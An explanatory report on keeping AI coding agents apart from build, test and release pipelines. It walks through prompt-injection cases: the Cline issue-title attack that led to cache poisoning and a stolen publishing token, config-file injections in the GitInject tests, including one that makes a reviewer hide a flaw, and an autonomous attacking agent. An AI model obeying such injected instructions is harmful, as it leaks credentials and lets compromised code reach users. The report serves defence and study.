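# Keeping AI coding tools separate from build, test and release systems in security-sensitive software

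## Where do AI coding tools touch the building, testing and release of software?

An AI coding tool is any program that uses a language model to write, change, review or test code. The simplest ones suggest the next few lines in an editor. A coding agent also runs commands, edits files and calls online services, often for long stretches without a person stepping in. Agents spread quickly after they appeared in the first half of 2025. Robbes (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for traces of agents and estimated that between 22% and 29% of the projects had adopted one.

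Projects that make operating systems, browsers or anonymity tools have to decide how much access AI coding tools may have to the systems that turn source code into a release. Their users install whatever the project publishes, usually automatically, and some could be arrested if their address leaked.

A pipeline is the automated sequence that builds, tests and publishes software after a change. Programmers usually call it CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. A job is one step of the pipeline, with its own machine or container and its own permissions. A credential is a key or token that proves to another system that its holder may do something. The most important ones here are release credentials, which let their holder publish or sign software in the project's name.

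### One change, from laptop to update

Suppose a volunteer at a browser project finds that a malformed image crashes the browser, and writes a ten-line fix. The table lists the steps the fix goes through to reach users. The order is typical, though the details vary between projects, and many build and test in one job.

| Step | What enters | What leaves | Credentials within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
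| Developer's machine | Source code, bug reports, downloaded libraries | A proposed change | The developer's logins, sometimes a signing key |
| Review | The change, its description, comments from anyone | Approval and a merge, or a request for more work | Reviewers' accounts, the review job's token |
| Tests | The change, libraries, files from earlier runs | Pass or fail, logs, files for later runs | The test job's token, any secrets the tests need |
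| Build | The merged source, compilers, libraries, files from earlier runs | The program that users will install | The build job's token |
| Signing | The finished program | The same program with a signature | The signing key |
| Publication | The signed program, release notes | An update on users' computers | The token for the download server or package registry |

The developer's laptop is the least supervised point on the path to release. Gumbley and Ryan point out in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers need elevated privileges and a lot of freedom. An agent running on the laptop can use both to install libraries, change configuration and run system commands. An attacker who gains control of the agent can move on to any production systems the developer can reach. A sandbox, which limits the files, networks and system functions a program can reach, reduces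 this risk if somebody sets one up.

Agents mostly write ordinary code, but they also change the files that define pipeline jobs, because projects keep those files next to the source. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (2026) reports that changes to these files made up 3.25% of 711,923 file changes that agents proposed. The share is small, but a single line in such a file can determine which job receives a secret.

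The volunteer then submits the fix as a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and discuss before a maintainer merges it. On a public project, anyone with an account can submit a pull request, file a bug report or comment. AI tools at this point mostly read and sort. On GitHub, they can be run by a workflow, a file that names an event and the jobs that GitHub starts when the event occurs. In *GHAgentCI*, Ogenrwot, Delgado Cervantes and colleagues (2026) inferred the task of 9,265 workflows that involve agents. Review made up 38.4% and triage, the sorting of bug reports and requests, 34.4%. Only 5.7% were for writing code.

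*GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) archives logs of these jobs. In the dotnet/maui-labs project, an agent received a change to four documentation files and dispatched three reviewer agents. One did not respond, and the agent selected its findings based on what the other two agreed on. In Home Assistant, a home-automation program, an agent handling a dependency update compared version 2.4.1 of a library with version 2.5.0 on security and other criteria, then posted its verdict as a comment.

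Much of the text that such agents read comes from strangers, which exposes them to prompt injection, where a model follows instructions in an outsider's text instead of treating the text as material to process. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) found at least one serious attack against the agents of every provider they tested. The damage an attack can do depends on what the job can access.

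Every job on GitHub Actions, the pipeline service examined in most of this research, has at least one credential, because GitHub creates a fresh token when the job starts. The token works only on the project's own repository (its store of code and history) and expires when the job ends, which is within six hours on GitHub's own machines. The project's settings determine what the token can do, but workflow authors often don't specify its permissions clearly. Ogenrwot and colleagues found that 85% of the agent workflows that a bug report or a comment can start restrict who may start them, but only 19% spell out the token's permissions. The others rely on a default.

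The event that starts a job also affects what the job can access. One common trigger, pull_request_target, can start a job in response to an outsider's change and still give it the main repository's token, secrets and cache. GitHub (2026) calls it one of the most commonly misused triggers. In June, GitHub changed its standard checkout tool, which copies the code onto the job's machine, to refuse common dangerous uses.

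GitHub starts nearly every job it hosts on a new virtual machine, but test and release jobs can still share files through a build cache, which keeps files from earlier runs so that later jobs can reuse them and save time. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, the branch or tag determines which jobs can share a cache, regardless of workflow or job. A file left by a test job can therefore reach the machine that builds the release, unless the project keeps the two caches separate.

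Agents also do some of their more ambitious work on failed tests. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026) describes three agents that work on them in dotnet/runtime, the repository of the .NET programming platform. Every 12 hours, the first agent goes through the test failures and files reports on them. The second reads those reports, attempts repairs and opens draft pull requests, or asks the responsible people for help when it cannot establish a fix. The third reviews the other two agents' work and the maintainers' reactions daily, then proposes edits to those agents' instructions. After maintainers rejected an attempt to change a cryptography test, the third agent proposed sending such cases to the domain's owners, and the maintainers merged that rule. People still review what the agents propose, including changes to the agents' own instructions.

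AI tools are scarce after the merge. The build job compiles the program, the signing job adds a cryptographic signature that lets users' computers recognise a genuine update, and the last job uploads the result. GitHub recommends conventional workflows, which run the same fixed steps each time, for builds, tests and deployments, and reserves agents for tasks that need interpretation. In the *GH-AWTrace* data, 13 of the 6,040 workflows with logs had any logs from a release event. That figure probably misses some cases, because a job that starts on a schedule or after a merge can also publish software, and the data cover only one format for agent workflows. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) lists release assistance among the tasks that projects already give to agents.

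### How many projects run agents in their pipelines

In September 2026 Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub for workflow files that reference ready-made agents from three large providers. They found about 30,300 files for Anthropic's Claude Code Action, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex Action and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI Action.

These are counts of files, not of active projects. One project can have several such files, and a file can sit in a repository for months without running. The *GH-AWTrace* collection, for example, contains 25,014 workflow files in GitHub's own agent format, but they belong to 5,051 repositories, about five files each. Over 90 days, Khelifi and colleagues obtained logs with any content for only 6,040 of the files. Some of the others probably ran as well, since GitHub deletes old logs and many downloads came back empty.

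Ogenrwot and colleagues looked for agents in the pipelines of about 196,000 repositories, each with at least 300 recorded changes and some activity in the past year. By early October 2026, 6,345 of the repositories (roughly 3%) had had an agent in the pipeline at some point, and 4,598 still did. Among repositories less than a year old, the share was 7.9%. An estimated 44% of adopters no longer have a detectable agent workflow a year later, though a few of those may only have moved the agent somewhere the search did not cover.

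Robbes's estimate of 22% to 29% for any use of agents comes from a different sample and an earlier date, so the exact difference between the two figures isn't meaningful. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that most use of coding agents happens outside the pipeline.

### Integrity and confidentiality

One thing a security-sensitive project needs to protect is the integrity of the software it ships. SLSA is an industry framework for securing the path from source code to user. Its *Supply chain threats* defines integrity as protection against tampering or unauthorised modification at any stage, and divides it into source integrity and build integrity. Roughly, source integrity means that the code is what its developers intended, and build integrity means that the program was built from that code.

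A project also has confidential information to protect: signing keys, tokens and sometimes an embargoed vulnerability, which is a security flaw kept secret until a fix is ready. The SLSA framework focuses first on integrity and second on availability, so a project could follow it closely and still leak the details of an unpublished flaw.

Measures that protect integrity often do nothing for confidentiality, and vice versa. Suppose the browser crash lets attackers take over a user's computer, and the project decides to keep it quiet for two weeks. A malformed image triggers the crash, and a carelessly written test job saves that image in the main branch's cache. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) announces that runs outsiders can start may still read this cache but no longer write to it. This protects integrity, because a stranger's pull request can't plant a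 file there for the release build to pick up. But the stranger's run can still restore the cache and read the image. GitHub warns of this risk and tells projects never to store sensitive data in a cache.

A restriction that prevents one risk can leave another. If the project runs a model on its own computer with no network connection, details of an embargoed flaw stay on that computer, but the fix the model writes may contain a new vulnerability. An agent with read-only access to the repository cannot change the code, but it usually sends the code it reads to the outside company that runs the model.

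### Four degrees of separation

A project can keep AI tools at any of four distances from its releases. The browser project could set them up as follows.

At the first level, a project uses no AI. People write and review every change, the pipeline runs only scripted jobs, and the contribution rules prohibit code from AI tools. That prohibition is the hardest part to enforce because a maintainer cannot easily tell how a stranger wrote a patch.

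The second degree allows AI only on developers' machines. Each developer runs an agent in a virtual machine that holds a copy of the source and no keys, reads what the agent wrote, and submits the change from outside the virtual machine under their own name. The pipeline does not change. The separation depends on where the keys are kept. If the maintainer who signs releases runs an agent without a sandbox on the laptop that holds the signing key, the agent could reach that key, whatever the project's written policy.

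At the third degree, AI works in test and review jobs that hold no release credentials. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which entered public preview in June, suits this arrangement (GitHub, 2026). In the default set-up GitHub describes, the agent's job starts with read-only permissions and receives none of the repository's secrets unless the workflow's author passes them in. A firewall limits which sites it can contact. The agent cannot post a comment or open a pull request itself, so it writes a proposal to a file. A second job scans the proposal for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious patches, and a third job with narrow permissions carries it out. The browser project would keep its release workflow separate from these jobs and have a named person approve each release run. A project that starts an agent directly from an ordinary workflow has to build these limits itself.

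A project can easily lose the third degree without noticing. An agent's job with no release credential can still write to a cache that the release build restores, so GitHub advises against sharing writable caches between untrusted and protected runs. What a permission allows can also change over time. If the browser project publishes a test version automatically after every merge, a token that can write to the main branch is effectively a release credential for that version.

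At the fourth degree, AI runs in release jobs. An agent might draft the release notes or repair a build that fails on release day, in the same job that holds the signing key or upload token. A successful prompt injection there can reach those credentials unless a sandbox stops it. For many tasks, the project gains little by taking this risk. A job without credentials can draft the notes and pass them to the release job, which handles them only as text. This returns the project to the third degree.

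## How can a stranger's text reach a release through an AI tool?

Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers install in their editor or run from a terminal. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added an AI agent to their GitHub project to sort incoming bug reports, which GitHub calls issues. Eight weeks later, somebody published a version of Cline that the maintainers had not made. The sorting agent never held a release credential, so on paper Cline was at the third degree of separation, where AI runs only in jobs that cannot publish anything.

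### From an issue title to a publishing token

The sorting job used Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which by default runs only for people who have write permission to the repository. Cline's maintainers turned that check off so the agent would respond to anyone who opened an issue. They also let the agent run shell commands, and their workflow copied each issue's title straight into the agent's prompt. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that a suitably worded title could lead the agent to install a software package of the attacker's choice. A package can run its own script while it installs, before the model can examine the code.

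The attacker would then control the machine running the sorting job. The job's only secrets were a token that could read the repository and write to issues, and the key used to pay for the model. If permissions had been the only connection between jobs, the damage would probably have been limited to spam in the issues and charges for using the model.

The build cache connected the sorting job to the job that published a test version of Cline every night. Both ran on the main branch, so both could use the same stored files. Rizwan (2026) points out in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, that any workflow in a repository can reach the cache, even one that never mentions caching. A maintainer who read the sorting workflow line by line would therefore not have seen the connection. Willison (2026) describes it slightly differently, as two workflows that used the same key for their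 stored libraries, but by Rizwan's account the sorting workflow did not need to use caching at all.

An attacker could replace the stored files even though GitHub lets nobody overwrite a cache entry and the sorting job lacked permission to delete one. GitHub limits the cache to 10 GB per repository unless the owner pays for more, and it discards the least recently used entries when the total goes over. It did this once a day until November 2025 and has done it immediately since then. An attacker could therefore fill the cache with junk, wait for the genuine entries to disappear and save new files under their names. The names were easy to predict because the nightly job derived them from the operating system and a fingerprint of a public file that lists Cline's dependencies.

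At about 02:00 UTC, the nightly job would restore and run the planted files. That job had the tokens for all the places where Cline publishes: npm, the JavaScript package registry, and two stores for editor extensions.

These tokens were for nightly versions. The production release had better protection, since its workflow didn't read from the cache and a maintainer had to approve each run. Neither measure helped, because a nightly token could also publish production versions to npm and both extension stores. The stores, the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, tie a token to a publisher rather than a particular extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions as the same publisher. On npm, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used one package for both kinds of release. Somebody with a token could therefore bypass the production workflow and its approval rule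 by uploading a package from their own computer.

### What is known about the theft

Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January 2026. He tried again by email and direct message over the next five weeks, received only a ticket number, and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the sorting workflow within 30 minutes and began replacing its tokens.

While replacing the npm token, a maintainer deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active. The team then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person wrote to Khan claiming to hold working credentials for npm and Open VSX. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked everything.

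At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which stayed up for about eight hours. The program itself was byte for byte the same as the previous release. The only addition was an instruction that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's machine, but the intruder could as easily have added something harmful.

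Khan demonstrated only the start of the chain. In his own copy of the repository, with his own model key, the agent ran the planted code in every attempt. He inferred the rest from Cline's configuration files and from his earlier success with the same cache technique elsewhere. He also found signs of a real intruder. Between 31 January and 3 February, several of Cline's nightly jobs failed in a way characteristic of Cacheract, a tool Khan had released to demonstrate cache attacks. He wrote that it was unclear whether the intruder had entered through the sorting agent, but he considered that the most obvious route.

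Rizwan confirms the weakness, the exposed token and the unauthorised release, but he describes the chain as something an attacker could do and never says how the token was actually stolen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited the agent. The agent is the likely entry point, and the failed nightly jobs are decent circumstantial evidence for this, but neither Khan nor Rizwan identifies an issue that carried the attack. This gap hardly matters for the repair, because any route into a job on the main branch would have led to the same cache and the same tokens.

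To prevent a repeat of the attack, Cline's maintainers removed the AI sorting and no longer use caches in any workflow that handles publishing credentials. Each run that publishes to npm now uses its own short-lived credential, so there is no long-lived token to steal. Each published version also has a provenance attestation, a signed statement that links it to a specific run and source version. When the team replaces a credential, it now tests whether the old one still works. Khan also recommended publishing nightly versions under a separate name and account, which would have made a stolen nightly token useless for publishing production releases.

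As worded, the read-only cache rule that GitHub introduced in June 2026 would cover a job like Cline's, since anyone can open an issue. But the rule depends on the event that starts the job, not on what the agent reads. GitHub treats scheduled runs as trusted, so the rule would not cover an agent that starts on a schedule and reads the day's bug reports, even though it reads just as much text from strangers. A project with such an agent still has to keep its release builds away from the shared cache.

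### Earlier warnings and what the vendors did

Cline's setting was a known hazard when the maintainers chose it. Seventeen days earlier, the security company Aikido had published Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, which describes a pattern in which a workflow puts a stranger's text into the prompt of an agent with access to secrets and tools. Daelman called the option that lets anyone start Claude Code Action "extremely dangerous". His main example was Google's repository for its coding agent, Gemini CLI. In a private copy with test credentials, an issue led the agent to write secrets into the issue's public text. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Daelman also says the pattern affects at least five Fortune 500 companies, but he doesn't name them, and Aikido sells a scanner for the problem.

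In April 2026, the researcher Aonan Guan published an attack he named Comment and Control. He and two colleagues from Johns Hopkins University used titles, comments and issue texts to extract credentials from Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review and Google's Gemini CLI Action, and got around the protections of GitHub's Copilot agent. The Copilot attack also needed someone at the project to assign the issue to the agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings. Anthropic rated its case critical, paid $100 and blocked one of the tools the attack had used. Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the agent's instructions. GitHub paid $500 and classified the problem as a known architectural limitation.

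According to Guan, none of this removed the cause. Anthropic's agent kept far more tools than a security review needs, and Google's kept all of its tools. Guan argued that an attack would still work in principle on Anthropic's repaired version, but he had not attempted a full one. His argument is plausible, because blocking a single tool leaves the attacker free to look for another.

### How common the weakness is

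These disclosures concern a handful of projects. To estimate how many others have the same problem, Wang and colleagues used TaintAWI, their version of taint analysis, which reads workflow files without running them. Taint analysis is an established technique that marks every value an outsider controls, tracks where those values go, and reports any that reach somewhere dangerous without passing an effective check.

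A workflow in the repository of OpenAI's Codex, which ran whenever somebody opened an issue, illustrates the method. One job put the issue's title and text into a prompt for Codex to choose suitable labels, and another job took the answer and ran a command to apply them. TaintAWI marks the title and text as tainted and follows them into the prompt. It already reports a weakness at that point, because Codex is an agent and could act on what it reads.

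An ordinary taint analysis can't trace the issue's title through the model, because no line of code copies the title into the answer. TaintAWI marks the answer as tainted too, on the assumption that anyone who can influence a prompt can influence whatever the model returns. It then follows the answer from one job into the next and reports a second weakness when the answer reaches the command that changes the labels.

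The last step is to look for a guard that keeps strangers from starting the job, such as a list of permitted users or a maintainer's approval. The Codex workflow permitted everyone, and OpenAI acknowledged the report about it. TaintAWI doesn't count a prompt line telling the model to ignore injected instructions as a guard, because the model reads that line together with the attack. Google's response to Comment and Control would not count either.

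Wang and colleagues applied TaintAWI to 13,392 workflows from 10,792 repositories. Outside text could reach an agent or a sensitive command in 881 workflows, and 362 of those had an effective guard. TaintAWI flagged the other 519. The researchers reviewed these by hand and judged 496 exploitable and 23 false alarms. Of the exploitable workflows, 153 had already been reported by other people but were still unfixed, and 343 were previously unknown. The 496 workflows belong to 440 repositories, about 4% of those examined.

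The researchers judged exploitability by reading the workflows closely. They did not attack the live projects, and they acknowledge that a missing secret or a broken workflow could stop some of the attacks in practice. The possible damage varies a lot. In 391 cases, an outsider could influence an operation that changes something on GitHub, which includes adding a label or posting a comment. In 307 cases, the path led to a shell command or another tool. A workflow can fall into both groups. The researchers don't report how many of the 496 could lead to a release. TaintAWI follows text through prompts, scripts and job outputs but doesn't model the build cache, so by its rules it would have flagged Cline's sorting job but missed the connection to the nightly release.

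Most of the weak workflows use GitHub's AI Inference, which sends a prompt to a model and returns the answer as text. It accounts for 393 of the 496 cases, although only 795 of the collected workflows use it. Claude Code Action appears in 5,212 workflows and accounts for 13 cases. People use the two tools for different things, but their designs also differ. Claude Code Action does not run for strangers unless somebody turns off the check that blocks them. AI Inference has no such check, so each project must write its own, and few do. Of the 881 workflows, 335 had an effective guard that came with the AI tool and 56 had one in the workflow itself, with some overlap. A security-sensitive project gets more protection from choosing a tool with a strict default than from relying on its volunteers to remember a condition in every workflow file.

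The count probably misses some attacks, because TaintAWI starts from text that the workflow passes to the agent, such as an issue's title. An agent can also fetch an issue on its own after it starts. Wang and colleagues recommend that the workflow pass only the issue's number and that the agent retrieve the text through a restricted command. Daelman's tests suggest that most of the protection in this approach comes from the restriction. He reports that when strangers could start Claude Code Action, attackers could nearly always obtain a privileged token, even if Claude had fetched the text with its own tools. If a project changes how the text arrives but doesn't restrict the agent's tools, it may hide the weakness from scanners without fixing it.

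Reporting the flaws was slow. The researchers prioritized 187 of the new cases, in repositories that showed some sign of use. For 102 of them, they found no private way to contact the maintainers. They reported the other 85 and had received 26 responses when they wrote the paper, so Cline's five weeks of silence were not unusual. Maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases.

### Attacks on live repositories

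Isbarov and colleagues ran the attacks on GitHub with their program, GitInject. For each run, GitInject creates a new public repository, installs a real agent workflow and opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack. GitHub runs the job as it would for any project. GitInject then checks through GitHub's interface whether a secret leaked or something changed, and deletes the repository.

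The researchers tried eleven attacks on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each one five times. Some attacks tried to steal credentials or list the owner's private repositories, some tried to make an AI reviewer overlook a flaw, and one ran up the owner's bill. Not every attack applies to every agent, so they tested 23 combinations, of which 15 succeeded.

The result depended heavily on where the attacker put the instructions. They can go in a configuration file, or in the description of a pull request or the text of an issue, which the agent receives as material for its task. Coding agents look in the repository for a configuration file with the project's conventions, called CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md depending on the provider, and follow it as though the owner had written it. An outsider can add such a file in a pull request. The job copies the proposed version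 of the project onto its machine, and the agent loads the outsider's file as trusted guidance before it starts to review the change.

The table shows how many of the applicable attacks succeeded against each model. It leaves out the attack on the owner's bill and two tests of Cline's agent.

| Model | Instructions in a description or issue | Instructions in a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
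| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in a description or an issue, and seven of the nine followed every instruction in a configuration file. Wording did not explain the difference, since in one pair of tests the same instruction to reveal Google's model key failed in all five runs from a description and succeeded in all five from a configuration file. The researchers also had a model reword two of the attacks in ten ways each. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, every version worked from the configuration file and none from the description.

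Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the newest models tested from Anthropic and OpenAI, resisted both configuration-file attacks. These results don't establish that better models will solve the problem, because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the most capable Gemini model in the study, followed the instructions in both files, and each model faced only two attacks.

The zeros in the middle column also need careful interpretation. Khan got Claude Opus 4.5 to run his code from an issue title every time he tried. The attacks that GitInject placed in issues asked the agent to publish a token or list private repositories, which a model can recognise as suspicious, whereas installing a package looks like ordinary work. A model that refuses to hand over a secret may still expose it by doing something that looks harmless.

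The attacks on AI reviewers required no stolen credential or shell command. In one, a pull request added a security module that checked a secret value, and the time the check took could help an attacker guess the value. The same pull request added a configuration file saying that a separate security team handled such checks, so the reviewer should not mention them. Claude followed the file and reported only unrelated problems. When the researchers left the file out, Claude found the flaw. This may be the more worrying kind of attack for a browser or an anonymity tool, because the flaw gets into the source code, and every later step then builds and signs it correctly.

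An attacker has already tried something similar. In the last week of February 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, attacked seven well-known repositories. InfoQ (2026) reports that its code ran in five of them. At one project that used Claude Code to review changes, the account replaced the configuration file with hostile instructions. Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems, says that Claude Code recognised the attempt and refused within 82 seconds. But two Claude models tested in GitInject obeyed such files in every run, and a maintainer can't know in advance whether a particular model will refuse a particular wording.

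GitHub's stricter checkout tool does not fully solve the problem either, because it guards against misuse of the pull_request_target trigger. The usual advice is to use the ordinary pull_request trigger, which keeps the main repository's secrets away from changes that come from outside copies of the repository. GitInject's Claude and Codex workflows already used the ordinary trigger, and attacks through the configuration files still worked, because the agent carries out the attack with whatever access it has.

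Two configuration-file attacks against Claude Code succeeded in all five runs on GitLab and Hugging Face, as they had on GitHub. A request in the description for a token failed on GitHub and GitLab but succeeded every time on Hugging Face. The researchers suspect that the Hugging Face agent trusts descriptions as much as configuration files, but they did not test this.

### Why simulated attacks gave the wrong answer

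Security researchers usually test agents in simulations, where a program stands in for the file system or the network and records what the agent tries to do. Isbarov and colleagues compared three such simulators with their own live tests on 69 combinations of attack, model and task. Fourteen of the attacks succeeded in the live tests. AgentDojo predicted four of these successes, but also predicted success for eight attacks that failed. InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none of the 14.

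Both of those simulators predicted that every attack would fail. Because most attacks do fail, they were still right in 79.7% of cases, more often than AgentDojo. A project that compared the tools by accuracy would therefore choose one that detects no successful attacks.

The simulators went wrong because the outcome often depended on a detail of GitHub's machines. For example, the checkout step saves the job's token to a file on disk by default, and OpenAI's sandbox let the agent read that file. A simulated machine has no such file, so an attempt to steal the token appears to fail. The simulators were not designed to imitate GitHub's pipelines, and a version that included these details would presumably do better.

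Live tests also showed that strangers could not use one attack on a release that had looked workable before testing. In this attack, a failing test produced an error message containing instructions, which were read by an agent assigned to repair failed tests. The agent then moved the label that marks version 1.0.0 to code that nobody had reviewed, so anyone who fetched that version would have received the unreviewed code. This worked in all five runs from the owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started, because GitHub leaves out a piece of information the workflow needs when a change comes from an outside copy of the repository. The project's maintainers had probably never thought about this detail, but it was what protected the project from strangers in this case. A contributor with permission to push code could still use the attack.

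### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also gave the agents five ordinary review tasks to see how much useful work each defence prevented.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Keep the checkout token off the disk | 6 of 9 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
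| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 3 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 0 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Cheap combination: token off the disk, restricted tools, no Markdown files | 2 of 9 | 4 of 5 |
| Full combination: the cheap one, for trusted authors only | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |

Keeping the token off the disk takes one line in the workflow file and has no drawbacks, so every project should do it, with or without AI. Restricting the agent's tools stopped the thefts that needed a shell command, but it couldn't stop the attacks on the reviewer's judgement, which succeed when the agent fails to mention something. Removing Markdown files, the format of the configuration files in these tests, stopped those attacks when they came from a configuration file, but it also hides legitimate documentation changes. And it covers only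 the files that the researchers tested. Some agents also load commands or tools from files in other formats, and providers keep adding new ones.

The cheap combination did not stop two attacks. In one, an outsider used the description to persuade the reviewer to approve a flawed change. In the other, an outsider ran up the owner's bill by submitting a very long description and getting the agent to write a very long answer. This cost the owner $1.11 per pull request with Claude Opus 4.7, which had resisted every other attack. A hundred such requests would cost about $111, which is more a nuisance than a threat to the software.

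The full combination's result of zero successful attacks is less impressive than it looks, because it comes from the rule that the agent runs only for trusted authors. That rule alone also stopped every attack, and the agent completed four tasks instead of three. All nine attacks came from strangers, so the rule was bound to stop them. The other measures are useful in situations that the test didn't include, such as a hostile configuration file that a maintainer has already merged, or a trusted author's stolen account. The rule also denies AI review to newcomers, whose changes probably need the most checking.

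GitHub also lets a maintainer approve each run by hand. This stops the attack only if the maintainer looks at the change and rejects the run, because an approved agent runs with the same exposure as before.

When the agent could advise but not merge, attacks still succeeded in nine out of nine cases, because GitInject counted a misleading review or a leaked secret as a success, whatever happened afterwards. The restriction does more to keep a stranger's code out of a release than this result suggests, because a person still has to merge the change. How much protection this gives depends on how closely that person reads a patch after the AI reviewer has found nothing wrong with it, which GitInject did not test.

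The defence tests left out the two attacks that arrive through issues, the route Khan described at Cline. The trusted-author rule should also work there if a project applies it to issues, since it prevents the agent from starting. But it would be more disruptive, because strangers write most of the bug reports the agent is meant to sort. For that job, Khan's more practical advice is to let the agent read files and use only the few GitHub functions it needs, without a general shell.

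All these numbers come from five runs per test. If none of *n* runs succeeds, the usual 95% range for the true success rate (the Wilson interval) goes up to *z*² / (*n* + *z*²), where *z* is 1.96. For five runs, that is 43%. If all five runs succeed, the range goes down to 57%.

The upper limit matters because an attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose an attack works one time in ten. A test of five runs would have a 59% chance of recording no successes, and the attack would appear in the table as "0 of 5". If attempts are independent, an attacker who opened 20 pull requests would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. On GitHub, every test in the study gave the same result in all five runs, which suggests that many of the true rates are close to zero or one. But on Hugging Face, one attack on a reviewer succeeded in one of five runs. A security-sensitive project should take "0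 of 5" to mean that a particular attack failed against a particular set-up, and plan its permissions as if the next attack will work.

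## What does a sandbox around a coding agent guarantee?

A sandbox matters most after an attack on the model succeeds, which happens often enough to plan for. In *CARI*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered Codex in 61.3% of trials and Claude Code in 58.7% by hiding instructions in the output of tests and services. A sandbox can still keep a compromised agent away from a signing key or an attacker's server, because the operating system enforces the limits whatever the model does.

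A sandbox that works as designed guarantees that a process and every program it starts stay within the limits set for that process. This guarantee doesn't cover what other programs later do with the files the process has written.

### How the main kinds work

A program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or a network connection, so the kernel is a natural place to enforce limits. On macOS, Seatbelt checks each request against a profile of permitted operations. On Linux, bubblewrap gives the program a private view of the machine, in which some files are missing or read-only and there may be no network. Agents can also use seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts which requests a program may make. These mechanisms start almost instantly, so they are practical for single commands. But the confined program still shares a kernel with everything else on the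 machine, and a flaw in that kernel can let it escape.

A container relies on much the same Linux features but has its own files, so a project can put the whole agent inside, along with its tools and libraries. It also shares the host's kernel. Its strength depends largely on which outside folders and connections the project exposes to it. A common mistake is to expose the socket that controls Docker, the container software. Anthropic warns in Claude Code's documentation that access to this socket effectively gives access to the host.

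A user-space kernel puts another program between the agent and the host's kernel. The best-known one, Google's gVisor, handles most of the agent's requests itself and passes only a limited set to the host. A project that uses it depends on gVisor's code and a smaller part of the host kernel, and the agent usually runs somewhat slower.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor separates it from the host. An agent that takes over the whole virtual machine still has to get through the hypervisor or misuse a shared folder to reach the host. Small virtual machines, such as Amazon's Firecracker, leave out most of the simulated hardware so that they start in a fraction of a second. The isolation also stops security software on the host from monitoring what happens inside the virtual machine. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, corporate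 customers complained about this, and for now their administrators can only retrieve event logs afterwards.

### What three agents allow by default

The table compares Claude Code, Codex on a developer's own machine, and Claude Cowork. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, but it also runs code, and it shows what difference a virtual machine makes.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Claude Cowork |
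|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of sandbox | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Seatbelt, or bubblewrap with seccomp | Virtual machine |
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| Commands can write to | The working folder and a temporary folder | The working folder and temporary folders | Folders the user shares |
| Commands can read | Almost the whole computer | Local files, unless a rule hides them | Folders the user shares |
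| Network for commands | No sites until someone approves them | Off | Approved sites only |

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Even then, if a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless it is configured to stop. On Windows, the sandbox needs a Linux environment. A project that requires its developers to use the sandbox therefore has to check that it is running.

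Default read access is a bigger problem for a maintainer who holds keys. Anthropic states that sandboxed commands can read credential files, and there is no built-in list of files to hide, so the user has to name each one. Codex also lets users hide chosen files, and OpenAI suggests doing this for local secrets.

A rule that hides a key from sandboxed commands does not hide it from the rest of Claude Code. The sandbox covers shell commands, but the agent's own file and web tools run outside it and follow separate permission rules. Add-on tool servers and automatically started scripts run with the user's full access. To confine all of these, Anthropic recommends running the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or its separate sandbox package. The browser project's keyless virtual machine at the second degree does this without relying on anyone to list the right files.

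### Network rules and hidden credentials

Many coding tasks need some network access, for example to download a library. Claude Code provides it through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections. A sandboxed command has no direct route to the network, so its traffic must go through the proxy, which checks the requested site against a list of allowed sites. The list starts empty, and the user normally decides whether to add a site the first time a command tries to reach it.

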